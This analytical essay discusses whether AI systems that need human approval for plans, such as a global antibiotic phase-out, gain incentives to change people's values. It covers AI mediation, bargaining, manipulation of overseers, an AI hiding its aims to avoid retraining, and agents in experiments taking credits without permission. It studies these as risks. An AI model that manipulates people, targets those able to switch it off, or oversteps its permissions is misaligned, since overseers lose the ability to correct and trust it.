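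Multiplying scores instead of adding them also removes one reason to exaggerate. If B multiplied all its scores by ten, the sums would become 21, 47 and 62, and the certificates would win. The products would all rise tenfold, so the phase-out would still come first. But B could still gain by lying selectively. If it claimed that the ban was worse than no agreement and that the phase-out was worth only 1, the certificates would win by 12 to 7, and B would really gain 6 instead of 4. So B may have an incentive to misreport its values even when nobody has a reason to change them.

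The result depends heavily on what the parties compare the plans with. davidad suggests a "random dictator", meaning that each party compares them with what it could expect if a lottery picked one party to decide everything alone. A would choose the ban and B the certificates, so a fair coin would give A 6.5 and B 3.5 on average. The phase-out, which gives A 7 and B 4, is the only plan that both countries prefer to the coin toss.

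A commenter objected that this baseline gives fanatics far too much power. Suppose A hated B and, as dictator, would impose the ban and also have an AI ruin B's farms. A would still score 11, but B would score −99, so B's expected score from the coin toss would fall to −46.5. The ban would now win with a product of about 214, against 25 for the phase-out. B would accept a gain of 1 instead of 4, although A had ruined nothing. The commenter argued that a tiny number of people who want heretics to suffer could similarly dominate a bargain among billions, because a powerful AI would be so good at hurting people.

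When some people's values are hateful, a bargain that respects everyone's existing values therefore leaves the hatred in place and disadvantages its targets. Using "no agreement" as the baseline would avoid this problem, but it would favour whichever country would lose least by walking away.

### What became of the scheme

In March 2024 davidad added a note to the 2022 draft saying that a newer programme, Safeguarded AI, had made it largely outdated. ARIA, a British research funding agency, backs the programme with £59 million. That October, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024) offered £3.4 million for research on how society could govern such systems, including bargaining methods that could handle "irreconcilable differences" in stakeholders' goals and attitudes to risk.

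Since then the programme has moved away from plans that need the world's agreement. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview with davidad, explains that the programme dropped its plan to fund a dedicated machine-learning team because general AI models were improving faster than he had expected and would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. In May 2026 Ammann, who now directs the programme, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that it also changed course because timely international consensus on its safety procedure had become less likely. The programme has moved the £18 million meant for machine learning into tools for mathematical modelling and proof. Their first main use will be in cybersecurity. The programme is due to end in 2027.

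Bargaining remains on its list of research questions. ARIA also funded *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026), which studies collective consent using social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. But the full sequence from wishes to vote still exists only as a design, and its main backer is now less hopeful that countries will agree to use anything like it.

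### Mediation and the Habermas Machine

A mediator can look for agreement without asking anyone to put a number on what they want. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with 5,734 people in the UK that tested an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, a theorist who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would agree.

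Participants, usually in groups of five, each wrote a short private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many possible group statements. Another predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and the system counted these predicted rankings like votes in a simulated election. Members then ranked the leading drafts themselves, criticised the winner and ranked a revised set. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, a follow-up paper by Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), reports that the simulated election did more than any other part of the system to produce statements that people endorsed.

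To compare the AI with human mediators, the researchers recruited 75 groups of six and made one member of each group the mediator. The mediators received training, and they earned a generous bonus whenever the group preferred their statement. Participants still chose the AI's statement 56 percent of the time. The AI's statements were longer (about 126 words against 105), but participants endorsed them more strongly even after the researchers controlled for length. The human mediators weren't professionals, so the result doesn't show that the AI could replace an experienced diplomat.

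The researchers had trained the AI only to write statements that people would endorse, but participants' own positions moved as well. They measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of a question. This gap grew by about eight points on average, roughly as if four people in a hundred had switched to the larger side. In the first set of groups, the share with everyone on the same side rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent. Participants reported that their view had moved closer to the group's in 30.1 percent of rounds and had not changed in 60.3 percent.

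Reading other people's opinions doesn't seem to explain this, because agreement didn't change in another 75 groups whose members read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator. An exploratory analysis found similar movement in rounds where the human mediator's statement had beaten the AI's, so a well-written compromise may move people whether a human or an AI writes it.

Positions moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority. The majority grew in 29 to 32 percent of the rounds that began with disagreement, and the minority grew in 20 to 26 percent. But the AI's revised statements gave minority opinions a weight of 0.36, more than the minorities' average share of their groups, which was 29 percent.

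Some shifts were larger in a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Over three weekly sessions, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 percent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 percent. Views on Brexit did not change. The researchers checked whether groups shifted further when the AI's statements leaned to one side and found no significant relationship. But their estimate was positive, with a p-value of 0.15, so they could have missed a modest effect. They also measured only which side a statement favoured, and a balanced statement can still contain a persuasive reason.

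These results are evidence that participants changed their policy preferences, and possibly their beliefs. They aren't evidence of changed values, because participants answered immediately after the discussions and nobody tested whether they judged other questions differently. Someone who came to favour imprisoning fewer people may have been persuaded by a new argument that drew on their existing concern about fairness or cost.

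Even so, a shift of this size could greatly affect a plan with a threshold. If countries decided independently, raising each one's chance of accepting the antibiotic plan from 0.90 to 0.94 would raise the plan's chance of success from about 58 to about 96 percent. Nobody knows whether mediation would move governments as much as it moved volunteers, but just by drafting good compromises, an AI mediator might determine whether the plan went ahead.

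It is less clear what people commit to when they endorse a statement. Tessler and colleagues note that people may do so because the statement fairly records their disagreement. That record is a reasonable goal for a discussion, but the antibiotic plan needs farmers to change how they treat their pigs. Participants in the experiments could endorse a statement without giving anything up.

Critics also question whether a mediator should aim for agreement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's objection that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation in which people think for themselves, and that Habermas never said deliberation should be organised around reaching consensus. The objection is strongest when a plan depends on the result, because a mediator that needs agreement has less reason to bring out a disagreement that would take another year to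 settle.

*Habermolt* (2026) points out that AI mediators can handle thousands of opinions, but participants must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops. To reduce this work, it proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. That might leave people's values untouched, since they wouldn't take part in the discussion themselves. But they would have to carry out an agreement without having heard the arguments for it, and I suspect many farmers would feel little obligation to do so.

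### Trading with people who want something else

Trade is the most optimistic option because the parties only need to agree on the exchange. An AI might want only to make paperclips, a standard example of a goal that no human shares. It could still do useful work for an employer and spend its wages on paperclips. Similarly, Thailand's farmers could join a certificate scheme to get the export price.

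People who expect such trade to last argue that seizing resources would usually be a worse deal for the AI. Conflict destroys wealth, and every ally a plot needs makes it more likely to leak. Even AI systems strong enough to take human property might prefer to uphold the law, because each will become obsolete when better systems arrive and will then need the same legal protection that people do.

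The argument depends on people having something to offer and being able to protect their interests. Orangutans have gained very little from voluntary exchange among humans. They can do things that humans can't, but nobody needs to trade with them for those abilities, and they can't take part in the institutions that decide what happens to their forests. Humans would start from a better position, since they own nearly everything and write the laws. It is unclear how long that would last among much more capable traders.

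Trades that people accept freely can also harm them. Although economists often treat a voluntary trade as good for both sides, people make systematic mistakes about what will benefit them. Suppose an AI company offers to monitor a farmer's pigs for free if the farmer stops using antibiotics. The farmer gladly accepts, and ten years later nobody on the farm can recognise a sick animal without the system. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar scenario in medicine, where senior radiologists lose their unaided skills through disuse and catch fewer of the errors that the AI misses.

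If an AI predicted such effects better than its customers did, it could offer them deals that they would accept and later regret. It wouldn't need to lie or change anyone's values. Screening out these deals would require a good account of what benefits people and where their judgement fails. Trade was appealing partly because an AI could deal fairly with people without such an account.

### Cicero and the game of Diplomacy

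The board game Diplomacy offers some evidence on how an AI wins cooperation from people. Seven players compete for control of Europe, and a player can rarely get far without help. Players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time, and nothing forces them to keep their promises.

In 2022, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues at Meta presented an AI player called Cicero in *Human-Level Play in the Game of Diplomacy*. A planning program predicted what the other players would do and chose Cicero's moves, and a language model wrote messages to match those moves. In 40 games in an anonymous online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game.

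Later work attributed more of this success to tactics and less to negotiation. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues ran about two dozen games between people and Cicero for *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), with more than 200 hours of human play. Cicero consistently outplayed people but had difficulty with both persuasion and deception.

Cicero is now an old system, so its weakness at persuasion is not strong evidence about current models. By 2025, Duffy, Paech and colleagues had shown in *Democratizing Diplomacy* that general language models could play the full game of Diplomacy without special training, and that larger models did best.

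Cicero's play in Diplomacy shows that an AI can get people to cooperate by working out which joint moves suit them, without being especially convincing. That supports the idea of fitting plans to what people already want. But the rules of Diplomacy fix each player's goal, so the game can't show whether an AI would try to change people's goals if it could. The game is also not a reassuring model of trade, because Cicero's allies agreed to moves that looked good to them at the time, and some of those moves helped Cicero beat them.

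### When wishes mislead or conflict

Bargaining, mediation and trade rely on what people say or choose as a guide to what they value. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that preferences mix values with impulse, social pressure, addiction and passing fads. If someone puts their career before their relationships, a record of their choices looks the same whether they are ambitious or giving in to pressure. The record also leaves out their reasons, which other people would need to argue with them or find a compromise.

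A farm minister might reject the phase-out because he or she cares about small farmers, or because a drug company pays for the party's campaigns. An AI that treated both refusals alike could make concessions to the drug company as if its interests were the country's values. Edelman and colleagues want AI systems to use richer models that represent why people care about something and how their values fit together. They acknowledge that this work is still mostly theoretical.

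More careful questions would help, but they can also influence the answers. davidad's elicitors would show people futures they would hate even though those futures satisfy their stated wishes, which should catch many errors. But after watching a realistic simulation of dying herds, a minister may adopt a new standard as well as state the old one more clearly. It may be impossible to examine people's values this closely without sometimes changing them.

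People's wishes can also change. Trivedi and colleagues point out that people and institutions adapt once an AI system is in use, so conditions come to differ from those its designers had in mind. They add that an arrangement coordinates people only while they accept it as legitimate. Otherwise they resist it, get around it or withdraw. A plan that fitted the wishes of 90 countries in 2027 might fit those of only 80 of them by 2032, and the AI would have to win agreement again.

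Sometimes no plan fits everyone, however well the AI understands them. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls human disagreement about how AI systems should behave "a fundamentally unsolvable problem" and suggests voting as one widely accepted way to manage it. A vote can settle which plan to choose, but if more than ten countries vote against the antibiotic plan, it still needs action from some of them.

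A lottery over several options can sometimes produce agreement when no single option would. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026) studies stakeholders who each have a minimum standard and will only say whether they accept or reject a proposal. The aim is to find a proposal they all accept or prove that none exists. In one example, 90 percent of users are sent to a powerful but risky AI model and 10 percent to a safer one, which may keep the overall risk within everyone's limits.

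Suppose that in the two-country bargain there is no money for vets, so the phase-out is impossible. Each country insists on an expected gain of at least 3. B rejects the ban and A rejects the certificates, but both would accept a coin toss between the two plans, which gives A an expected gain of 6.5 and B 3.5. A coin toss works better for decisions that recur many times than for a single treaty, because the country that loses the toss is left with a plan it had already refused.

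If each country insisted on at least 5, no lottery would satisfy both, even if the phase-out were available again. The AI would have to invent a better plan, go ahead without one of the countries, or get one of them to settle for less.

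## The argument that needing agreement creates the incentive to influence people

In the bargain between countries A and B, the AI has a reason to make B settle for less only because it needs B's consent. If the plan could go ahead without B, the AI would have no reason to change B's minimum standard or the values behind it.

This suggests an argument opposite to the one about exposure. If an AI's plan works only when people approve it, the AI has a reason to change their values, because those values affect whether they approve. It would lack this reason if it could act alone. The argument applies to any AI that wants its plan to succeed and can affect what people value, even if it doesn't dislike people or want power.

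### Drawing the incentive as a diagram

The causal influence diagrams that Carroll and colleagues use to define incentives come from Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*. For the antibiotic plan, one path of arrows from the AI's decision to its goal is:

the AI's message → people's values → governments' approval → the plan goes ahead → fewer resistant infections

The diagram also has paths to approval through people's beliefs, the terms of the plan, and the rewards on offer, so it contains all four routes to agreement.

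A system has an *instrumental control incentive* on a feature if its decision's effect on that feature changes the system's results, with the decision's other effects held fixed. Suppose the AI's best choice is to send out film from a crowded pig shed. The film changes voters' values, and each country then accepts the plan with probability 0.95, which gives the plan about a 99 percent chance. Now suppose the film's other effects stay the same, but voters have the values they would have had if the AI had sent a table of projected losses. If each country's probability falls to 0.90, the plan's chance falls to about 58 percent. The difference comes entirely from the effect on voters' values, so the AI has an instrumental control incentive on them.

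In symbols, there is an incentive on a feature *X* if E[*U* with *X* as it would be under decision *d*] ≠ E[*U*]. *U* is the system's utility (the quantity it acts to increase), *d* is some alternative decision, and both expectations depend on the information available to the system when it decides. The inequality must hold for every optimal policy.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path like the one above passes through the feature. Checking for a path doesn't require estimating probabilities, so incentives are easy to look for. But a path shows only that an incentive is possible. If the film changed voters' values but governments ignored the change, the incentive would be zero.

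The definition leaves out features that an AI would benefit from controlling but can't control, such as the values voters held before the AI said anything. It also leaves out side effects. If every good message happened to make people fonder of pigs, but this made no difference to the plan, the AI would have no incentive to cause that effect.

Everitt and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends posts to get clicks. Posts affect users' opinions, which affect what they click on. Emotional users may be easier to predict, so the system could get more clicks by showing posts that stir up strong emotions. The antibiotic plan has the same structure, with governments' approval in place of clicks.

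Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't compare the strength of different incentives. The diagram shows that the AI may have a reason to change people's values and a reason to change the plan, but not which is stronger. Carroll and colleagues add that this depends on how easily the system can influence people. A system will often have an incentive to influence people when doing so is easy, but not when it takes too much effort. Time also matters. A recommender can't get someone addicted with one post, but it might with a thousand, and treaty negotiations can last for years.

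### Removing the need for approval

If governments had already put an AI in charge of every factory that makes antibiotics, it could stop sales to farms without asking anyone. Its plan would no longer depend on people's approval, so it would have no incentive to change their values to win that approval.

Farmers could buy smuggled drugs, and governments could take the factories back. People's values affect whether they do these things, so the AI would still have a reason to influence those values.

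Aaron Clark's *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that this applies to almost any goal that takes time to achieve. If people can stop an AI at any moment, its plan's expected value falls by the probability that they stop it times the average loss when they do. Clark says the AI could respond by complying with people's wishes, making itself indispensable, influencing the people who might intervene, or removing them. It would choose by comparing the drawbacks and benefits of each.

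Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 5 percent chance that someone stops the factory plan, and that the plan is worth nothing if stopped. Influencing people can then add at most 5 percentage points to the plan's chance of success. When the plan needed approval from 90 countries and had a 58 percent chance, influence could add up to 42 points, so removing the need for approval has removed most of the incentive.

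However, the 5 percent figure is plausible only if people don't much mind the plan. Governments that would have voted against it are also the most likely to seize the factories if the AI goes ahead anyway. If the chance of intervention were 42 percent, the incentive to influence people would be as large as before. Removing the need for approval therefore reduces this incentive most for the plans that people object to least.

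An AI that needs 90 signatures has to make governments care enough to act. If it only had to avoid obstruction, making them lose interest may be enough, and that might be easier to do and harder to notice.

An AI could also direct its influence at the people able to stop it, such as its operators and regulators. Clark points out that these people are usually a tiny part of the population. Suppose an AI wants to maximise the total welfare of 8 billion people, and 8,000 of them can switch it off. Even if manipulating those 8,000 destroyed all their welfare, the total would fall by only about one part in a million, so the AI's benevolent goal would do little to protect them. They would be protected if the AI followed a strict rule against interfering with their freedom to judge, or if it counted everyone as worse off when their overseers lose that freedom.

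Clark's argument assumes that the AI sees no benefit in being corrected. An AI that expects people to catch its mistakes has a reason to keep their judgement intact. If a minister refuses the antibiotic plan because the vaccines spoil in the heat, changing the minister's values would remove a useful warning. An AI that treats refusals as evidence about its plan has less to gain from preventing them than one that treats them only as obstacles.

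Even if an AI sees no such benefit, its need for people protects them in one clear way. An AI that needs farmers to change how they raise animals can't achieve its aim by getting rid of the farmers. Needing people makes influencing them more attractive partly because it makes some worse options useless.

### Changing values a little

Some AI systems might want to change people's values for their own sake. In *Partial value takeover without world takeover* (2024), Katja Grace considers an AI with unusual values that isn't capable enough to take over the world. She thinks it would usually do better to promote its values straight away, although researchers often expect such a system to hide its aims until it is more powerful.

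Her example is an AI that wants things near the letter X to have red vertical stripes. To spread this preference, it could design a flag, invent slang, or make videos. If it talked to billions of people every day, it could discuss its values directly, or speak as though everyone already shared them. People's tastes in music, houses and family size have changed enormously without anyone taking over the world, so this kind of change doesn't seem far-fetched.

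Grace also questions the assumption that complete control is uniquely valuable. Control over 1 percent of the world might bring something like 1 percent of the future in expectation. If so, an AI with a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking over everything would do ten times better by reliably gaining 1 percent.

If Grace is right, people should expect somewhat less hidden scheming, because many AI systems would be promoting their values openly. But they should also expect powerful attempts to change human values before any AI could take over, and at worst, people could lose nearly everything they care about before then. Grace isn't sure the result would be bad, and says she hasn't thought about the idea in depth. For example, if an AI gradually made people's written symbols more pleasing to itself and people still enjoyed using them, both sides might gain.

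How bad the incentive to influence people would be depends on what the AI wants. Almost any human values are compatible with an AI satisfied with a few striped flags, but not with one that wants everybody to spend all day painting stripes.

The case for openness has a weakness. A chatbot that openly promotes odd values risks more than the few readers a human blogger would lose, because its developer may retrain it. This gives it a reason to prefer the subtler methods on Grace's list, such as taking its values for granted in conversation, which would be much harder to spot than a manifesto.

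Grace says her argument works best for superficial changes, in what people happen to want or make. In the terms used here, those are mostly changes of preference, but a new preference may be enough to get a plan adopted, as the example of De Beers's diamonds suggests.

### Competition for adoption

The argument so far has involved one AI with one plan. In practice, several companies or governments might each have an AI proposing its own plan, and countries might be able to adopt only one.

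Suppose two AIs offer rival antibiotic plans. If both simply fit their plans to existing values, each has a 50 percent chance of adoption. An AI that also tries to change people's values raises its chance to 80 percent if its rival doesn't do the same, at a cost equal to 10 points. The scores are then:

| | Rival only fits its plan | Rival also changes values |
|---|---|---|
| **AI only fits its plan** | 50 | 20 |
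| **AI also changes values** | 70 | 40 |

Changing values gives the higher score whatever the rival does, but if both do it, each gets 40 instead of 50. Both would prefer that neither tried to change anyone's values, but neither can bring that about alone.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, discusses this kind of pressure in *Decoupling deliberation from competition*. He uses "deliberation" to mean people working out what they want, partly by talking to one another. Competition includes making money, campaigning and fighting wars, and it pushes people to adopt whatever ideas spread best. Christiano hopes to separate the two, so that AI systems could compete on people's behalf and keep them safe while people take their time to decide what to do with the results.

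Persuasion is hard to separate in this way, because people need to hear one another's arguments to deliberate, and the same conversations let them manipulate each other. Christiano doesn't think building AI systems that faithfully try to do what their users want would solve this. A faithful AI might manipulate other people because its owner wants to win, so the incentive can arise even if no AI has strange goals of its own.

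He suggests that people could agree to avoid some kinds of manipulation, or deliberate in separate groups for a long time before meeting again. Neither would be easy with the antibiotic plan, since 90 countries must reach a common decision while they still have working drugs.

Wei Dai, replying to Christiano, worried about the opposite danger, that good habits of reasoning might decay without competition. Those habits may have spread largely because societies that had them won wars and grew rich. Dai guessed that bad deliberation would reduce the future's potential value by well over half. Christiano guessed a loss of about 10 percent from mistakes that the wisest people alive today could avoid, and another 10 percent from mistakes that are harder to avoid. Even Christiano's lower guess makes protecting deliberation a serious problem.

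Some experimental evidence suggests that competition rewards dishonest persuasion. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. In the election task, a model wrote competing statements for a real candidate, and 20 simulated voters with different personalities chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the statements that won.

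One of the models, Llama, won about 55 percent of its matchups against its untrained version, and the share of its campaign statements that contained disinformation rose from 5.1 to 6.4 percent. Across both models and all the tasks, harmful content increased in 18 of 20 comparisons, even when the models were instructed to stay truthful. The exceptions were Llama's social media posts, which became more accurate. In a separate test, people preferred one trained model's sales pitches to the original model's in 56 percent of 925 comparisons.

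El and Zou's results support the claim that competing for approval can make AI messages less honest. But their voters were simulated, and the study didn't measure whether the messages changed anyone's values.

Companies that sell AI systems face similar pressure. According to *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026), a company in a crowded market can gain more users by making its system agree with them and seem trustworthy than by publishing information that would let them check whether it is. A company whose AI advised governments might do the same.

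Competition can also help restrain AI systems. Each rival would have a good reason to expose the other's manipulation, and an AI might be better at detecting it than a journalist. In the example, a high enough risk of exposure by the rival would make changing people's values the worse choice. How much this helps depends on whether AI systems improve faster at detecting manipulation than at hiding it.

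### From useful to pursued

An incentive to change people's values doesn't show that an AI will try to change them. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) criticises a common form of this mistake. Many writers argue that power would help an AI with almost any goal, and conclude that most advanced AI systems would seek it. Thorstad distinguishes the claim that something would help an agent achieve its goals from the claim that the agent is likely to pursue it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

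An AI could likewise recognise that changing voters' values would help its antibiotic plan, but refuse because it cares about honesty. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) discusses scenarios in which one goal determines everything an AI does, and argues that people pursue different and even conflicting aims depending on the situation, and that language models take most of their values from texts people wrote.

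In a small demonstration, Thorstad asked GPT-4o, by then an old model, to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused to infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research, and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model could identify what was wrong with the idea, but it is weaker evidence of what a system would do if it had the power to act.

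The objection works best against extreme behaviour. Thorstad's main target is the claim that AI systems would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and most people find world domination unappealing. But plenty of decent people who would never rob a bank use milder forms of influence, such as choosing their most moving example when they argue for a cause. An AI that aims to save lives, help animals and please its developer might find that showing the pig film serves all three aims. And if language models learn their values from human texts, they can learn to manipulate from the same texts, as Carroll and colleagues point out.

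In experiments, how useful an action is affects whether current AI agents take it, though not reliably. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models realistic office tasks on a computer. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, which broke the rules in most versions. In one task, an agent had to keep a cloud service from slowing down when its budget ran short. The agent could scale the service back and ask for more money, or take credits from another team without permission.

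The agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 percent. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of those cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. Telling the agents that the task was critical made no difference. Blocking the official procedure raised the number of cases from 4 to 37 out of 210. When the rules allowed the shortcut, agents took it 7.6 percentage points less often if it was useless than if it was useful.

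None of the shortcuts involved changing anyone's values, and the tasks were short. Still, the result suggests that people should worry most when an AI can't make its plan acceptable to enough countries by fitting it to their existing values. With no honest way to succeed, some systems may become much more willing to use a forbidden one. But even without a permitted solution, most of the agents in the experiment didn't cheat. On the budget task, for example, GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished.

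An AI may also change people's values without intending to. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines the outcomes a system intends as those that give it reasons to choose its policy. If the film changes voters' values, but the AI would have sent it even if nobody's values could change, simply because it is informative, then the AI didn't intend the change.

### Training an AI to ignore one route

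Developers might be able to remove the incentive instead of hoping that an AI resists it. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the system that recommends posts for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions, instead of for actual clicks. Changing those opinions would then bring no extra reward.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, turn this into a general method. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately manipulating it. A person's political beliefs might be an example. The developers choose a default action, estimate how the delicate part would evolve after it, and score every other action as though the delicate part had evolved that way.

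For the antibiotic plan, the default might be that the AI publishes nothing. The developers would estimate what voters would value in that case, then score each message by how many countries would accept the plan if their voters held those values. The pig film would get credit for any facts it conveyed but not for changing anyone's standards. davidad's scheme similarly records people's wishes before the search for a plan begins.

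The method removes a reason to change people's values, but the film could still change them as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues say their approach is safe only if the delicate part is stable, meaning actions not aimed at it are unlikely to damage it. They compare a stable part to a puzzle box that opens if someone presses the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. People's political beliefs may be fairly stable in this sense, though nobody has proved it.

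The scores are also hard to calculate. For effects over more than one step, experiments generally can't isolate the part that runs through the delicate state, so developers need a causal model they can trust. They would also have to decide where beliefs end and values begin. If they included beliefs in the delicate state, the AI would get no credit for telling a minister something true. But if they left too much out, the AI could change people's moral outlook and get credit for informing them.

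### Closing the gap from both sides

AI alignment usually means bringing an AI's goals into line with people's, but the goals would also match if people adopted the AI's. A contributor to an AI safety forum illustrated this with a story in which people worship an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips. By the end, nobody disagrees with the AI, and the last person alive gladly drinks poison so that it can continue.

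The story is extreme, although 39 members of the Heaven's Gate cult did kill themselves in 1997 because of what they had come to believe. They were a small group, and their deaths don't show that whole countries would do the same. A more ordinary problem is that if 95 countries approve the antibiotic plan, their approval doesn't show whether the AI improved the plan or changed the voters' values. Asking the voters afterwards may not help, because people whose values have changed will tend to judge the change by their new values. It would be more informative to record, before the AI starts making its case, which terms each country would accept.

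Treating agreement as a gap also helps reconcile the two arguments about dependence. Suppose the AI's preferred plan is 10 steps away from anything that enough countries would accept. The AI can move the plan, move people's values, or do some of each. Small changes are easy and large ones are hard, so suppose the difficulty of moving the plan is the square of the number of steps, and moving people's values the same distance is nine times as hard.

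Moving only the plan, by 10 steps, takes 10² = 100 units of effort. Moving the plan by 9 steps and people by 1 takes 81 + 9 = 90, and no other split takes less. The AI would therefore mostly change the plan, but it would still gain a little by changing people.

| Gap between the plan and what people accept | Cost of moving people, relative to moving the plan | Distance the AI would move people | Saving compared with fitting alone |
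|---|---|---|---|
| 0 steps | any | 0 | 0 |
| 3 steps | 9 times | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 10 steps | 9 times | 1 | 10 |
| 10 steps | the same | 5 | 50 |

These figures leave out the risk of exposure. If starting any campaign to change values carried an expected loss of more than 10 from that risk, the AI in the third row would leave people's values alone. In the last row, where influence is easy, the expected loss would have to be more than 50 to have the same effect.

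Both arguments can be right because they make different comparisons. People who think dependence protects human values compare fitting a plan to those values with changing them, and conclude that fitting the plan is usually easier. People who think dependence endangers those values compare an AI that needs agreement with one that doesn't. An AI that doesn't need agreement doesn't have to reconcile its plan with people's values, except where a conflict might lead them to obstruct it. An AI that needs agreement has a reason to influence people, though it may have a stronger reason not to.

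More parties mean more chances of exposure, but they also make it harder to find a plan that suits everyone, so the gap may grow. In the model, the gain from changing people's values grows with the square of this gap. An AI asked for a plan that most countries already nearly accept therefore has little to gain from influencing them, while an AI with the same goals has much more to gain if asked for a plan they would hate.

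The model can't determine how hard it is to influence people in practice. If AI systems become so persuasive that influencing people is as easy as redrafting a treaty, the risk of exposure will be almost the only thing left to restrain them. The model also assumes that an AI compares the effort and risk of its options before it acts, but a system could become persuasive in training without ever making that comparison.

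## How selection for approval can persuade without intent

A system can become persuasive without weighing its options if people keep whichever of its outputs they like best. Suppose a developer has an AI write a thousand versions of the antibiotic plan, each presented differently, and asks officials to rate them. One version happens to open with film from a crowded pig shed. Officials rate it highest, partly because the film has changed how they feel about farming. The AI may have included the film more or less at random, but 90 governments will now see it because that version was rated highest.

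*Selection for approval* means choosing or training outputs by how well people rate them. In Carroll and colleagues' terms, the ratings create an incentive to influence people, but there may be no intent, because nothing in the process has to plan for that influence.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a harmless case in which developers trained a chatbot to earn "love" reactions from users. The share of its messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72 to 2.8 percent. Users generally give these reactions at the end of a conversation, so the training favoured messages that sounded like an ending. The most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye in every reply, although presumably nobody wanted it to cut conversations short.

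### A rating made of quality and appeal

Suppose each plan's rating is the sum of two things:

rating = quality + appeal

Quality is how well the plan would work. Appeal is everything else that makes people like it, such as a moving story or a flattering tone. Both are measured in points above or below the average plan, and each follows a bell curve, independently of the other. Quality has a standard deviation of 10, so about two-thirds of plans are within 10 points of the average.

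The best-rated of 1,000 plans will be about 3.24 standard deviations above the average rating. On average, appeal accounts for *a*² / (*q*² + *a*²) of that lead and quality for the rest, where *q* and *a* are the standard deviations of quality and appeal.

| Standard deviation of appeal | Winner's rating | Part due to quality | Part due to appeal | Appeal's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.4 | 32.4 | 0 | 0% |
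| 5 | 36.2 | 29.0 | 7.2 | 20% |
| 10 | 45.8 | 22.9 | 22.9 | 50% |
| 20 | 72.5 | 14.5 | 58.0 | 80% |

When appeal varies twice as much as quality, it accounts for four-fifths of the winner's lead. The winner's quality is then less than half as far above average as that of the best plan in the pile. This winner also has the highest rating in the table, so a very high rating can be a sign that the ratings are misleading.

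Adding more raters would average out only individual whims. If the pig film moves nearly everyone, its effect remains in the average. Making appeal vary less between plans would help more, for example by giving every plan the same format and length. Cutting the standard deviation of appeal from 20 to 5 would double the winning plan's quality, from 14.5 to 29.0. But a standard format can't remove the appeal of what a plan promises, such as a popular subsidy that does nothing about resistance.

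AI-written research ideas have looked better as proposals than they turned out to be in practice. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 expert researchers carried out randomly assigned ideas, some written by experts and some by an AI. Once reviewers could see the finished work, scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ones. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the overall score fell by 1.98 points for the AI ideas and 0.63 for the human ideas. Reviewers had first rated the AI ideas well ahead on expected effectiveness, at 6.00 against 4.83, but rated them slightly behind after seeing the results, at 4.13 against 4.78.

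The AI system had produced 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament, so selecting for appeal probably explains part of the drop. The experiment can't separate this from other causes, such as reviewers becoming stricter once there were results to check. It also tested models that are now old, so the gap may be smaller today.

### Siren worlds and longer searches

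In the example, selection still helps because the winner is better than an average plan. But selection can do harm when a few plans are extremely appealing.

In a thought experiment from an AI safety forum, a superintelligent AI is secretly evil. Its developers have restricted it to proposing future worlds, and it must faithfully create any world that people approve after inspecting it. The AI's best strategy is to design a *siren world*, which looks irresistible to inspectors but contains terrible suffering where they won't look. A whole world is far more complicated than any set of checks, so the AI has many places to hide it. The inspection might even change the inspectors, by confirming their half-formed ideas about a good life until they feel they understand their own values better than ever.

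Siren worlds are possible without an AI or anyone else designing them, so a search for the world that best passes inspection could find one even if nobody wants to deceive. Perhaps good worlds would outnumber them, since hiding misery takes extra work. But the search would also find *marketing worlds*, which hide no particular evil and have every feature tuned to impress the inspector. A world of human-like puppets might score higher than a good world because the puppets could spend all day telling any observer that they are happy, which people in a good world don't do.

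The antibiotic plan could fail in a similar way. If inspectors judged plans by how many resistant infections hospitals would report, they might choose one that discouraged testing.

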